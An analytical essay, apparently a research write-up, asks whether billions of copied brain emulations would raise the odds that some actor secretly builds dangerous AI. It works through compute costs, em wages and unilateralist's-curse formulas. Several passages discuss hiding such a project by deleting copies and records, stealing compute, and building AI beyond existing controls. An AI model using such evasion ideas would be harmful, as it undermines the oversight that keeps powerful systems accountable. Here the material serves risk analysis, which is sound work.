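# Would billions of copied, emulated minds make it likelier that someone builds unsafe AI?

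## Background: emulated minds, designed AI and the unilateralist's curse

A whole brain emulation is a software model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one yet. The idea interests people who study AI risk because software is easy to copy. A society that could run one emulated scientist could soon run a great many, perhaps billions, and some of them might have the skill to build a powerful and dangerous AI alone. Whether their numbers would make unsafe AI more likely is a question for neuroscience, AI safety and the theory of group decisions.

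### What an emulation is

The field still takes its terms from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the roadmap's central distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, while an emulation reproduces them by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably invent a memory if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters because predictions about how emulations would behave rely on what we know of people,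 and that knowledge applies only if the copy works the way the person did.

Emulating a brain means scanning it, modelling it and running the model. Researchers first record activity in living brains to learn how neurons behave. They then chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, image every section and trace the wiring to produce a map called a connectome. Finally, they write equations for the neurons and synapses, tune these with the recordings, and run the network on a computer with a real or simulated body attached. The mapping destroys the brain, so with present methods the first human emulation would be of someone who had died.

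An emulation is software, and the economist Robin Hanson (2016) worked out many of the consequences in *The Age of Em*. Copying an emulation produces a second mind with exactly the same memories and habits, and the two begin to diverge as soon as their experiences differ. An employer could therefore train one emulation for a job and make a million copies of it. All the emulations descended from one original person form a copy clan. Operators could also save an emulation, and Hanson thinks they could afford to do so every five minutes of the emulation's own time. They could delete it, and he expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. They could also reset it by replacing the running copy with a fresh one from an earlier saved state.

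Speed is adjustable too. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times faster. A thousand emulations at human speed would then cost about as much as one running a thousand times faster, and the fast one would experience nearly three years each day. Redesigning a mind would be much harder. Hanson assumes that people will still understand brains too poorly to make more than small tweaks.

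### Designed AI and why it could be dangerous

Designed AI is AI that people build by engineering or training, without copying a brain. Writers on emulation often call it "de novo AI", and it includes the large language models behind today's chatbots. An emulation would start out with human motives, while a designed AI has whatever aims its builders manage to specify or its training happens to reward.

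*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways that can go wrong: accidents from badly specified objectives, misuse by malicious people, loss of control over autonomous systems that pursue harmful goals, and races between companies that push unsafe systems into use. Anna Salamon gives a more general reason for worry in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) An intelligent system with goals changes the world to suit them, and the more intelligent it is, the deeper the changes it can make. Most changes on a very large scale would kill us. Possible values also vary far more widely than the values of animals do, so only a small share of them would lead a powerful system to leave human life intact.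 Salamon treats this as background and does not defend it at length, but if she is right, a builder could cause a disaster through carelessness, without any ill will.

Salamon also expects fast change after the first such system because people can copy it, they can move it to faster hardware, its copies can coordinate easily, and it can work on improving its own design. The first three reasons also apply to emulations.

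### Why a world of emulations might not last

The main claim of Salamon's talk, that emulation "is not a stable state", is based on this overlap. If human researchers can design a powerful AI, emulations of them can too, and sooner, because they can run faster and in greater numbers. A world with emulations will therefore eventually have designed AI, unless research somehow stops for good.

She sees other sources of instability. Experimenters could try different versions of emulated brains, as evolution did with biological ones, and different ways of educating them, then spread any improvement across all the available hardware at once. A single clan of copies might gain power through trade or hacking and use it to invent powerful AI. Long competition could also eliminate human values that don't help anyone win.

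The core argument needs only two premises, that people could design such an AI and that emulations would be at least as good at it as people. Progress in designed AI has made the first premise easier to accept than it was when Salamon spoke. The second nearly follows from the definition of an emulation, provided the emulated researchers have the equipment and time. The exception is a lasting stop to dangerous research, which a society of emulations might try to bring about through restraint, loyalty among copies, surveillance and limits on copying.

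A world that develops emulations first would have to survive two transitions, the arrival of emulations and the later arrival of powerful designed AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives his view that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that the balance becomes unclear when the risk from the second is added. Salamon thought emulation would probably improve the odds overall. Whether emulation should come first remains in dispute.

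### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why the number of people able to act matters. Suppose that several people can each take, alone, a step that will affect everyone, and that all of them want only the common good. Each judges separately whether the step would do good, and every judgement contains some error. If the step is in fact harmful, most of them may see this and hold back, but one person who overrates it badly enough will go ahead anyway. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that the group contains such a person. The group therefore takes harmful steps too often, because its most optimistic member in effect decides for everybody.

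Australia's rabbits are an example of the unilateralist's curse. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two sent from England. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. The animals multiplied, destroyed large areas of farmland and became one of the country's most hated pests, regardless of how many other landowners had not introduced any.

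The unilateralist's curse can arise even if nobody is selfish or inclined to optimism. The average judgement in a large group may be very good while the highest is far too high, and the highest one leads to action. Real groups also contain reckless and malicious people, who add to the danger from honest mistakes.

In AI, the curse applies to capable actors, meaning any person, team or clan that could build a dangerous designed AI without anyone's help or permission. Each additional capable actor adds a chance that someone wrongly decides to go ahead, as long as the new actor's judgement is at least partly independent. Copies of one person would tend to make the same mistakes, so a billion copies may add far fewer than a billion chances, and how many fewer has to be calculated.

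### Where things stand in late 2026

Designed AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Hanson assumed that it would be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrived, so emulated workers would be in demand for a long time. But trained systems can already converse, write software and trace neurons for scientists who map brains, while nobody has emulated a mouse's brain, let alone a human's.

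The most complex nervous system anyone appears to have run from its measured wiring is a fruit fly's. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues turned a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons and connected it to a simulated body. They used an earlier model's parameters without retuning them. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources across nine arenas with obstacles. When they shuffled the wiring so that each neuron had different partners but the same number and type of connections, the figure fell to 18%. When they replayed the fly's leg commands with its senses cut off, it reached about 2%.

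The shuffled network matters because of a dispute earlier in the year. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, although its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that the model covers only a handful of behaviours and largely lacks learning. Two weeks later, a team under the biologist Bing Wen Brunton posted a paper in which a simulated worm's nervous system made a fly's body walk, after the team had trained the link between them. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceding that its model "is not a full blown copy of a fly".

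Minnick and colleagues used no trained link, and their shuffled network shows that the real wiring contributed to the fly's behaviour, though how much is unclear. A hand-written rule calculated each turn towards or away from a smell, using the strength and direction of the fly's preference supplied by the network. The model also has no neuromodulation (the chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits behave) and no spontaneous activity. In separate tests, seven of 15 nerve pathways with known functions fully met the researchers' criteria.

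This is still not an emulation on a strict definition. Max Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that an emulation needs a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience, and that no existing model has them all. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) is somewhat less strict about an earlier fly model with 127,400 neurons, which it accepts as a genuine whole-brain model with highly simplified neurons.

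A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the fly model. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated that number in 2024, at 1/120 of natural speed. But Schons explains that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the result was a very large simulation rather than an emulation of one person's brain. Stanford's new "digital twin" of the human brain will not be an emulation of one person either, because the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging data from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

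In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system in *A connectomics milestone*, but wrote that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, puts full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish three to eight years away, and a human emulation probably a few decades away. Schons also expects a human emulation within decades, but the two forecasts are hardly independent, since the Allen Institute's article draws on a report that Schons helped to write.

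Expert forecasts about digital minds suggest the same order of arrival. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience, including both brain simulations and designed AI. The median estimates were a 20% chance that such systems would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected machine-learning systems to get there first. Assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median estimates implied that within five years digital minds could match a billion humans in their collective capacity for welfare. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.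 The dates also cover conscious machines of any kind, so they are not forecasts of emulation specifically.

### Futures in which the question still matters

Designed AI is so far ahead that emulations are unlikely to come first unless something holds designed AI back, as a long halt could. If governments stopped the development of more powerful AI for several decades while brain research continued, emulations might arrive during the halt, and every emulated researcher with enough skill and hardware could then break it. The halt would have to cover designed AI but not emulations. Caviola and Saad asked about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, and opinion leaned slightly in favour, but such a ban would also cover conscious emulations and so delay both technologies. A halt might also slow brain mapping, which increasingly relies on AI tools.

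Emulations could instead come later, with AI's help. Salamon raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI might produce emulations, which would then produce more sophisticated AI. AI already helps in a modest way with brain mapping. Schons recalls a 2023 estimate that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million, thanks to better microscopy, protein labels that give neurons distinct colours, and an AI system that traces them.

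In that future, powerful designed AI already exists when the emulations arrive, and the danger is that an emulation builds another AI without the controls that restrain the existing one. How much the number of emulations matters would depend on who controls the existing AI. A singleton, a single decision-making order able to enforce its rules everywhere, might stop most would-be builders, however many there were. If power remained divided, each new capable actor would add to the risk.

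## What an emulation would need to build AI in private

A capable actor must be able to complete a whole project without depending on anyone who could refuse. This rules out a brilliant engineer with no computing power and a rich clan whose landlord inspects everything it runs. A wealthy biological human qualifies if the copies they hire will do the work without asking what it is for. To estimate how many such actors a population of billions might contain, suppose one emulated engineer wants to secretly build a powerful designed AI.

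### Turning one engineer into a team

The engineer first rents computers, some to run minds on and some to train AI on. Staffing the project is then easy, because one emulation can be trained and then copied, while an employer of humans must normally pay, one way or another, to educate each worker. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said an emulated worker's wage would be the rent of the hardware, plus the cost of training one emulation divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training cost as much as running the mind for ten years, and there were a thousand copies, each copy's share would be a hundredth of a year's running cost.

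The copies might also work better than the original usually does. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) proposed saving an emulation when it was most rested and focused, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. He thought this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson estimates that copies who last no longer than a working day would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they had learned would be lost. For longer jobs, Shulman suggested saving a new state once a copy had studied the material.

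A thousand copies of one engineer know only what that engineer knows. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected large families of copies to be at a disadvantage in creative work because they would think alike. If the project needed experts in chips or computer security, the engineer would have to retrain some copies, which takes subjective years, or find other people to copy. A less scrupulous builder with enough hardware could steal copies of experts instead of recruiting them. Hanson warned in the same essay that if pirates stole one copy of an emulation, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves.

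### Choosing a speed

Running one emulated mind at ten times ordinary speed costs about as much as running ten at ordinary speed. A few fast minds may suit a secret project better than many slower ones, since they need less coordination and fewer of them could leak the secret. Hanson imagines very fast individuals or small teams spending their whole subjective lives on a single piece of software.

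Running an emulated mind faster does not speed up the chips that train an AI. Suppose a project needs ten years of thinking and two years of computer runs, and each run has to finish before the next stage of thinking can start. The project takes twelve years at human speed, three years at ten times human speed, and two years and about four days at a thousand times human speed. Beyond a certain point, extra speed saves almost no time. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would also experience a three-month training run as about 250 years, unless someone paused it.

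This limits one of the hopes in Salamon's talk. She pointed out that a country with a four-year lead in an arms race could give emulations four thousand years to design safety measures by running them at a thousand times human speed. The emulations could use all that time to read, prove theorems and argue, but they would have only four years to train AI systems and see how those systems behaved.

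### Running experiments and removing the evidence

AI developers learn a lot from trial runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, distinguishes a developer's total spending on research computing from the cost of the final training run. Better engineers may need fewer trials because they choose them well, and emulation makes good engineers cheap to hire. But each trial they still run uses the same chips for the same time, whoever designed it.

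After each stage, the engineer can delete the copies and keep their results. An employer of humans could not remove witnesses so easily, or with their consent. Emulations willing to work on these terms may not be hard to find. Hanson thinks they would regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they had chosen not to remember, and in his 1994 essay he compared it to forgetting a party after drinking too much.

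However, the engineer would have to delete records and archived copies as well as the workers. Hanson also expects emulations to record their lives, to want reliable histories of who was copied from whom, and to keep archived copies that could later show what someone knew and intended. Landlords, power companies and banks would have records too. It is a separate question whether inspectors could find the hardware from these traces, and whether the remaining copies would keep quiet. The AI itself might provide little evidence. Epoch AI already has to estimate the computing power used for some models from their test scores, because the developers publish too little, and an unreleased model has no public scores.

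### Training the final system

The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is that of xAI's language model Grok 4, which used about 5×10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Such figures go out of date quickly, because the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If we assume, for scale, that one chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size would take 100,000 chips nearly five months. Using Epoch AI's database, Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023.

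Emulation does not directly reduce this cost. A builder could use fewer chips for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A tenth of the chips would do the same work in about four years and might attract less attention. But chips and methods would improve during those years, so a rival who started later could finish first with a better system.

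### Why most emulations would be poor

Most emulations could not afford such a run if Hanson and Shulman are right about wages. Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who does not mind whether there are more people like her. She will agree to be copied if the copy can earn enough for a life worth living. The copy needs no savings, because a lender can buy its hardware and take repayment out of its wages. Copying therefore continues until wages fall to the lowest she will accept. Even a few such lawyers could bring down pay across the profession, and a large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of whichever one would work for the least.

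Shulman reaches the same result from the price of hardware. As long as a skilled emulation can earn more than its computer costs to rent, someone can profit by making another copy. The extra workers push wages down, and their demand for computers pushes rents up, until the two are equal. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand scanned people were competing for jobs and a thousand useful small changes to their minds were available.

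Wages could stay higher in several ways. Few people today would work for bare subsistence, and Hanson accepted in 1994 that copying would stop sooner if values stayed as they are. But he expected selection to change those values, because the capable people willing to work for the least would be copied most. Governments could tax or restrict copying, and a clan could limit its own numbers. Shulman thought that a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, could avoid excessive copying, keep its labour scarce and spend the profits on further experiments "or other projects". Such a group would have the expert staff and spare money that a private AI project needs.

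Designed AI is currently ahead of emulation, which suggests that emulations would earn lower wages. Hanson's economy depends on strong demand for emulated workers. If a designed AI could do the same job on less hardware, wages might fall below the cost of running an emulation, and emulations would exist only where somebody chose to pay for them. They would then be even less able to fund an AI project, and people would need a reason other than profit to run billions of them.

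### How many could afford it

None of these authors estimates how many actors could build AI in private, but a rough calculation can set an upper limit. Hanson assumed in his 1994 essay that running a brain at human speed would take 10¹⁵ instructions per second, or about 3×10²² a year. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, the computation used to train Grok 4 would run one emulation for about 16,000 years. An emulation that saved a tenth of its running costs each year would need 160,000 years to pay for that much computation, so practically nobody on subsistence wages could train such a model alone.

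A clan could afford the training run. Suppose that a billion emulations are divided equally among a thousand clans. The run would take the equivalent of about six days of computing by a clan's million members. Hanson expects emulation hardware to be specialised, so the members could not simply use their own machines for training and would have to pool money to rent other chips. Pooling money on this scale would be normal in the economy he describes, where the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages and clans borrow and invest as units.

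By the same reasoning, the number of actors who can each run a project is at most the computing power available for such projects divided by the amount one project needs. If a billion emulations could spare 1% of the computing power they run on, they could do about 630 training runs the size of Grok 4's each year. Grok 4 has not caused a catastrophe, so a dangerous system may need much more. If it needed a hundred times as much, they could do about six runs a year, and if it needed ten thousand times as much, one every 16 years.

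The number of possible runs depends heavily on how much computing power an emulation needs, and it rises as emulations need more. If a brain took a thousand times more computing power than Hanson assumed, a world that ran a billion of them would have to contain a thousand times more hardware. The 630 runs would become 630,000, which is still only one for every 1,600 minds. The real number of actors would be lower, because some would own far more than they needed for one project. The same people could form different coalitions, but they could not spend the same money in each.

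The number of capable actors would therefore depend mostly on how computing power and wealth were divided, and much less directly on the number of minds. A billion poor emulations acting separately might include no capable actors, while the same billion in well-funded clans might include several hundred.

Emulation could also increase the number of actors outside the emulated population who are able to build AI in private, even if every emulation remained poor. Hanson argued in 1994 that much of emulations' wages could go towards repaying loans if emulations competed hard enough and the law did not restrict investors too much. Much of the wealth could then belong to the investors, who might include ordinary humans. Today a rich person who wanted a private AI project would have to persuade scarce experts to join it, and some would refuse or tell others. If that person could instead hire a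 thousand copies of a compliant expert, money would be the only scarce thing the project needed.

### Cheaper computing and stolen computing

Falling hardware prices would help the poorest emulations less if their wages fell too. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a growth model in which human wages rise at first as machines improve, but can eventually fall as fast as computer prices. If emulated workers' wages follow hardware prices in the same way, a 90% fall in the price of computing would reduce both the cost of a training run and a worker's income, and the run would still cost the equivalent of 16,000 years of that worker's existence. Cheaper chips would help people whose wealth was in something else, such as land or savings.

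Better algorithms would reduce the computing a project needs, whoever runs it. A hundredfold improvement would cut the 16,000 years to 160, and a firm with a few thousand emulated employees might then be able to afford the project.

Poor actors could also steal computing power they could not buy, for example through the hacking that Salamon mentioned. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The owners of the rest could rent it out, pool it or lose it to intruders. But few single sites would have enough for a thief who needed to work quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A thief would probably have to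 take computing power from many sites and make it work together.

### The "Moore's Law of Mad Science"

Salamon's talk includes a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. He calls this the "Moore's Law of Mad Science", after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His point is that better tools let less able people do the same damage.

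If the threshold fell from 145 to 135 on the usual IQ scale, which would take 15 years, about seven times as many people would be above it. Anyone who could copy one engineer above the threshold could add far more qualified minds in an afternoon. Once emulations exist, a shortage of clever people no longer gives much protection, even if the threshold stops falling.

Salamon replied that the law would stop for emulations, because they would speed up as computers did. A computer that is ten times faster seems no better to a mind that also runs ten times faster. She thought this would help emulations keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with. Hanson had observed in 1994 that fast emulations would find computers slow and so use them less.

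The reply is convincing about supervision, since a fast mind watching a training run has more time to notice problems. It is less convincing about who could build a dangerous system. A training run needs a certain number of operations, however long the wait feels, and better chips still make those operations cheaper and faster. Emulations also do not have to speed up. A builder who stayed at human speed would pay a tenth as much to run as one who was ten times faster, and could spend the difference on training. A reckless emulation could therefore avoid the effect Salamon describes, though careful ones would benefit from it.

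### The factoring records of September 2026

Two code-breaking records are a small test of how far cheap expertise can replace a large organisation. Both involve RSA numbers, which a security company published in 1991. Each is the product of two secret prime numbers, which the company challenged people to find. RSA encryption relies on this being hard for much larger numbers.

In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the work took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is a year's work by one processor core) on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* quotes a member of that team who expects RSA-260 to need roughly three times as much computing.

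Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, found the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, about two weeks after starting the main computation. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak-language summary of Lu's technical account, puts the work at about 4,900 GPU-days, worth an estimated $414,000. GPUs are the chips that most AI developers use for training. Lu used a known algorithm and existing open-source software. AI coding agents called Devin helped him write and optimise the GPU code, tune its settings and organise the computation.

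Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that he had factored a 270-digit number with Anthropic's model Claude. He too used existing software adapted for GPUs. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Weis works at Anthropic and used otherwise idle chips, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

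Here the AI agents supplied skilled labour that one person could direct, as emulated engineers would for a private project. The hardware still cost money, but the agents' labour also made its use more efficient. Lu cut the cost of sieving, the stage that took more than three-quarters of his computing, to about a tenth of what the best publicly known methods needed. A team of emulated engineers might find similar savings in AI training, so cheap labour could also lower the hardware bill. The size of those savings is uncertain, because moving old software to faster chips produces a large gain that nobody can repeat on the same chips.

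The RSA-260 result also shows how little outsiders may learn from a finished product about how it was made. Lu first joked that he had used "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American reported that he had seemingly done it without AI. His technical account, published six days after he found the factors, showed otherwise. Colleagues may well have known what he was doing, but the public did not learn of a computation worth hundreds of thousands of dollars until he announced it.

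Factoring is easier than building an AI in one respect. Anyone can check the answer with a single division, but a builder would have no comparably simple way to test whether a new AI was safe. Lu and Weis also had access to spare chips through their work at AI companies, which few people have. Hardware can remain a limit even when expertise is easy to get. Ivezic says that ordinary computers still cannot factor RSA-2048, a size in practical use. The largest AI training runs cost roughly a thousand times Lu's estimate. An employee would struggle to take that much computing time from idle machines unnoticed, but a large clan could pay for it.

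## How the odds of a bad decision grow with numbers, and why copies count for less

A clan that can afford to train a dangerous AI still has to decide to do it. The chance that somebody makes that decision depends on how many capable actors there are, how bad the project is, how much the actors' judgements vary and whether they make the same mistakes. The standard formula for the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone errs independently. Copies of one person would not, so the formula needs an extra term to describe a world of emulations.

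### The formula for independent actors

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, N actors each estimate a step's true value to everybody, V*, which is negative if the step would do harm. Each estimate equals V* plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. F(d) is the probability that an error is no greater than d. When V* is negative, an actor goes ahead only if the error is greater than −V*, which happens with probability

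p = 1 − F(−V*).

All N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose errors follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that V* is −1, so the harm is about the size of a typical error. One actor alone has a 16% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth does it anyway.

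The formula closely resembles the winner's curse in auction theory. Bidders err in both directions when they estimate what an item is worth, but the winner is usually whoever guessed highest, and so tends to overpay. The problem gets worse as more bidders join. Bostrom and colleagues kept this structure but replaced the bidder's private gain with the common good.

They also contrast their result with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that members judge independently and are right more often than not. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases. But there is an 88% chance that at least one adviser is wrong, which makes the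 same group dangerous if any member can act alone.

Adding actors eventually makes a bad decision almost certain. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) give a short proof in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper. If each of n actors has some chance p of an error large enough to make it go ahead, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. The exception is when errors have an upper limit and the project is so bad that even the largest error would not make it look worthwhile. A general tendency towards pessimism can delay this rise in risk but not prevent it.

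### How bad a project has to be before nobody misjudges it

Solving the formula in reverse shows how harmful a project must be for the chance of anyone starting it to stay below 1%. The threshold is 2.3 standard deviations for a single actor, about 3.1 for ten, 4.3 for a thousand, 5.6 for a million and 6.7 for a billion. Increasing the number of actors a hundred-million-fold, from ten to a billion, therefore only slightly more than doubles the threshold.

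This should reassure us about obviously terrible projects but worry us about the rest. If a project's true value is −4, the chance that at least one of ten actors starts it is 0.03%. With a hundred thousand actors, the chance is 96%, and among a billion, about 32,000 would think the project was a good idea.

The margin grows slowly because the bell curve has thin tails. Errors become rare so quickly as they get larger that it takes many more actors to produce one that is only slightly worse. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) gives the general rule that the largest of N normal errors grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If errors instead followed a power law, with the chance of an error larger than x falling in proportion to 1/x^α, the largest would grow as N^(1/α). If α were 3, a thousand times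 as many actors would make the worst error ten times as large.

There is good evidence that expert errors have fat tails. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) collected 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories, and checked how often two measurements of the same quantity differed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed. If errors were normally distributed, two measurements would differ by more than five standard uncertainties about once in 1.7 million comparisons. They differed by that much in 12% of the comparisons between laboratories, and in 6% even when national laboratories compared official measurement standards. The differences fitted a Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, and α was mostly around 2 or 3.

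If actors' errors followed such a curve with α equal to 3, the margin needed to keep the risk below 1% would be 5.9 standard deviations for ten actors and about 2,800 for a billion. No plausible project is that obviously bad, so at least one of a billion independent actors would misjudge almost any bad project.

Bailey's data cover measurements, whereas a builder has to judge whether an untried machine is safe, and that judgement is probably less reliable. Physicists can repeat a measurement under different conditions, and they still miss things. For the first five years of a particle collider near Geneva, nobody realised that stray current from electric trains was affecting measurements of a particle's mass. Bailey attributes the fat tails to mistakes and unforeseen influences like this, and anyone judging a new kind of AI would face many of both.

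### A few hundred originals

A billion emulations would be copies of far fewer people. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that most would descend from "a few hundred humans", the ones who turn out to be most productive in such an economy. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he explained that ten billion people might be available for scanning, but employers who can copy the best few as often as they like have little use for the others. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, puts the upper end at about a thousand originals, each with billions or even trillions of copies.

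This concentration is a market forecast that depends on free copying and strong competition. If the forecast is right, the emulated population might make closer to 300 independent judgements than a billion.

### Splitting the error into a clan part and a private part

How much closer depends on how alike the copies' judgements remain. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors may share information, but they do not calculate how this would affect the curse. None of these authors has applied the formula to emulations, so the figures below are an illustration with invented inputs.

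Suppose each copy's error is the sum of two normal errors, one with variance r that the whole clan shares and one with variance 1 − r that is unique to that copy. Each copy's total error still has a standard deviation of 1, and r is the correlation between the errors of two copies in the same clan. When r is 1, all members judge identically, and when r is 0, they are no more alike than strangers.

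Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use the same construction to study committees that approve a proposal when at least k of n members do. The unilateralist's curse is the case where k is 1. They prove that as the correlation approaches 1, a committee of fixed size behaves like a single member, whatever its voting rule, so a clan of perfectly identical judges would count as one actor.

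In this example, a billion emulations are divided equally into 300 clans of about 3.3 million, and a project has a true value of −4. We assume for now that every copy has the means to build it. Each copy has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of misjudging the project.

| Correlation within a clan (r) | Chance that at least one copy goes ahead | Number of independent actors posing the same risk |
|---|---|---|
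| 1 | 0.95% | 300 |
| 0.999 | 1.8% | about 580 |
| 0.99 | 6.6% | about 2,100 |
| 0.95 | 40% | about 16,000 |
| 0.9 | 84% | about 57,000 |
| 0 | practically 100% | 1 billion |

The risk rises quickly because a clan of millions contains some very unusual members. The most optimistic of 3.3 million copies will typically have a private error about 5.1 times the usual size. At r = 0.99, the usual private error is 0.1, so this copy is about 0.5 more optimistic than the clan as a whole. The shared error then has to reach only 3.5 instead of 4 for somebody to act, and the chance of that is about 1 in 4,400 per clan. At r = 0.9, the usual private error is 0.32, so the most optimistic copy is 1.6 more optimistic than the clan. The shared error then has to reach only 2.4, and the chance is about 1 in 165 per clan. With 300 such clans, somebody in at least one of them will probably act.

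At r = 0.9, a billion copies pose the same risk as only 57,000 independent people, but that is still far too many for a project of this kind. In this example, copying keeps the risk low only if the copies remain almost identical in judgement.

The usual way of counting correlated opinions would miss this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between members' errors. Applied to the copies' estimates at r = 0.9, the formula makes each clan worth 1.1 independent opinions and all 300 clans together worth 333. That number is right for averaging the estimates, because private errors cancel out in an average, but when each copy can act on its own, the largest private error is the one that matters.

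Clan size matters too, though less than one might expect. If each of the 300 clans had a thousand members, the risk at r = 0.9 would be 24%, compared with 84% for clans of 3.3 million and 1% for 300 single emulations. More clans would also raise the risk. With a thousand clans of a million members each, it would be about 3% for identical copies and 99% at r = 0.9.

The true value of −4 is a convenient choice because copying makes a large difference there. At −2, 300 clans of identical copies would already have a 99.9% chance of producing a builder, so their similarity would offer almost no protection. At −6, a billion independent people would have a 63% chance, while a billion copies at r = 0.9 would have about a 0.06% chance. Copying therefore reduces the risk most for projects so bad that very few people would favour them.

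Fat tails would remove much of that protection. If the private errors followed the t-distribution with α = 3, then at r = 0.99 and V* = −4, about 3,300 of the billion copies would have a private error large enough to make them go ahead, even if the clan's shared judgement was exactly right. A copy could make such an error because its data was corrupted or because someone had deceived it. Its 3.3 million relatives' better judgement would help only if they could stop it.

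### How alike copies' judgements would be

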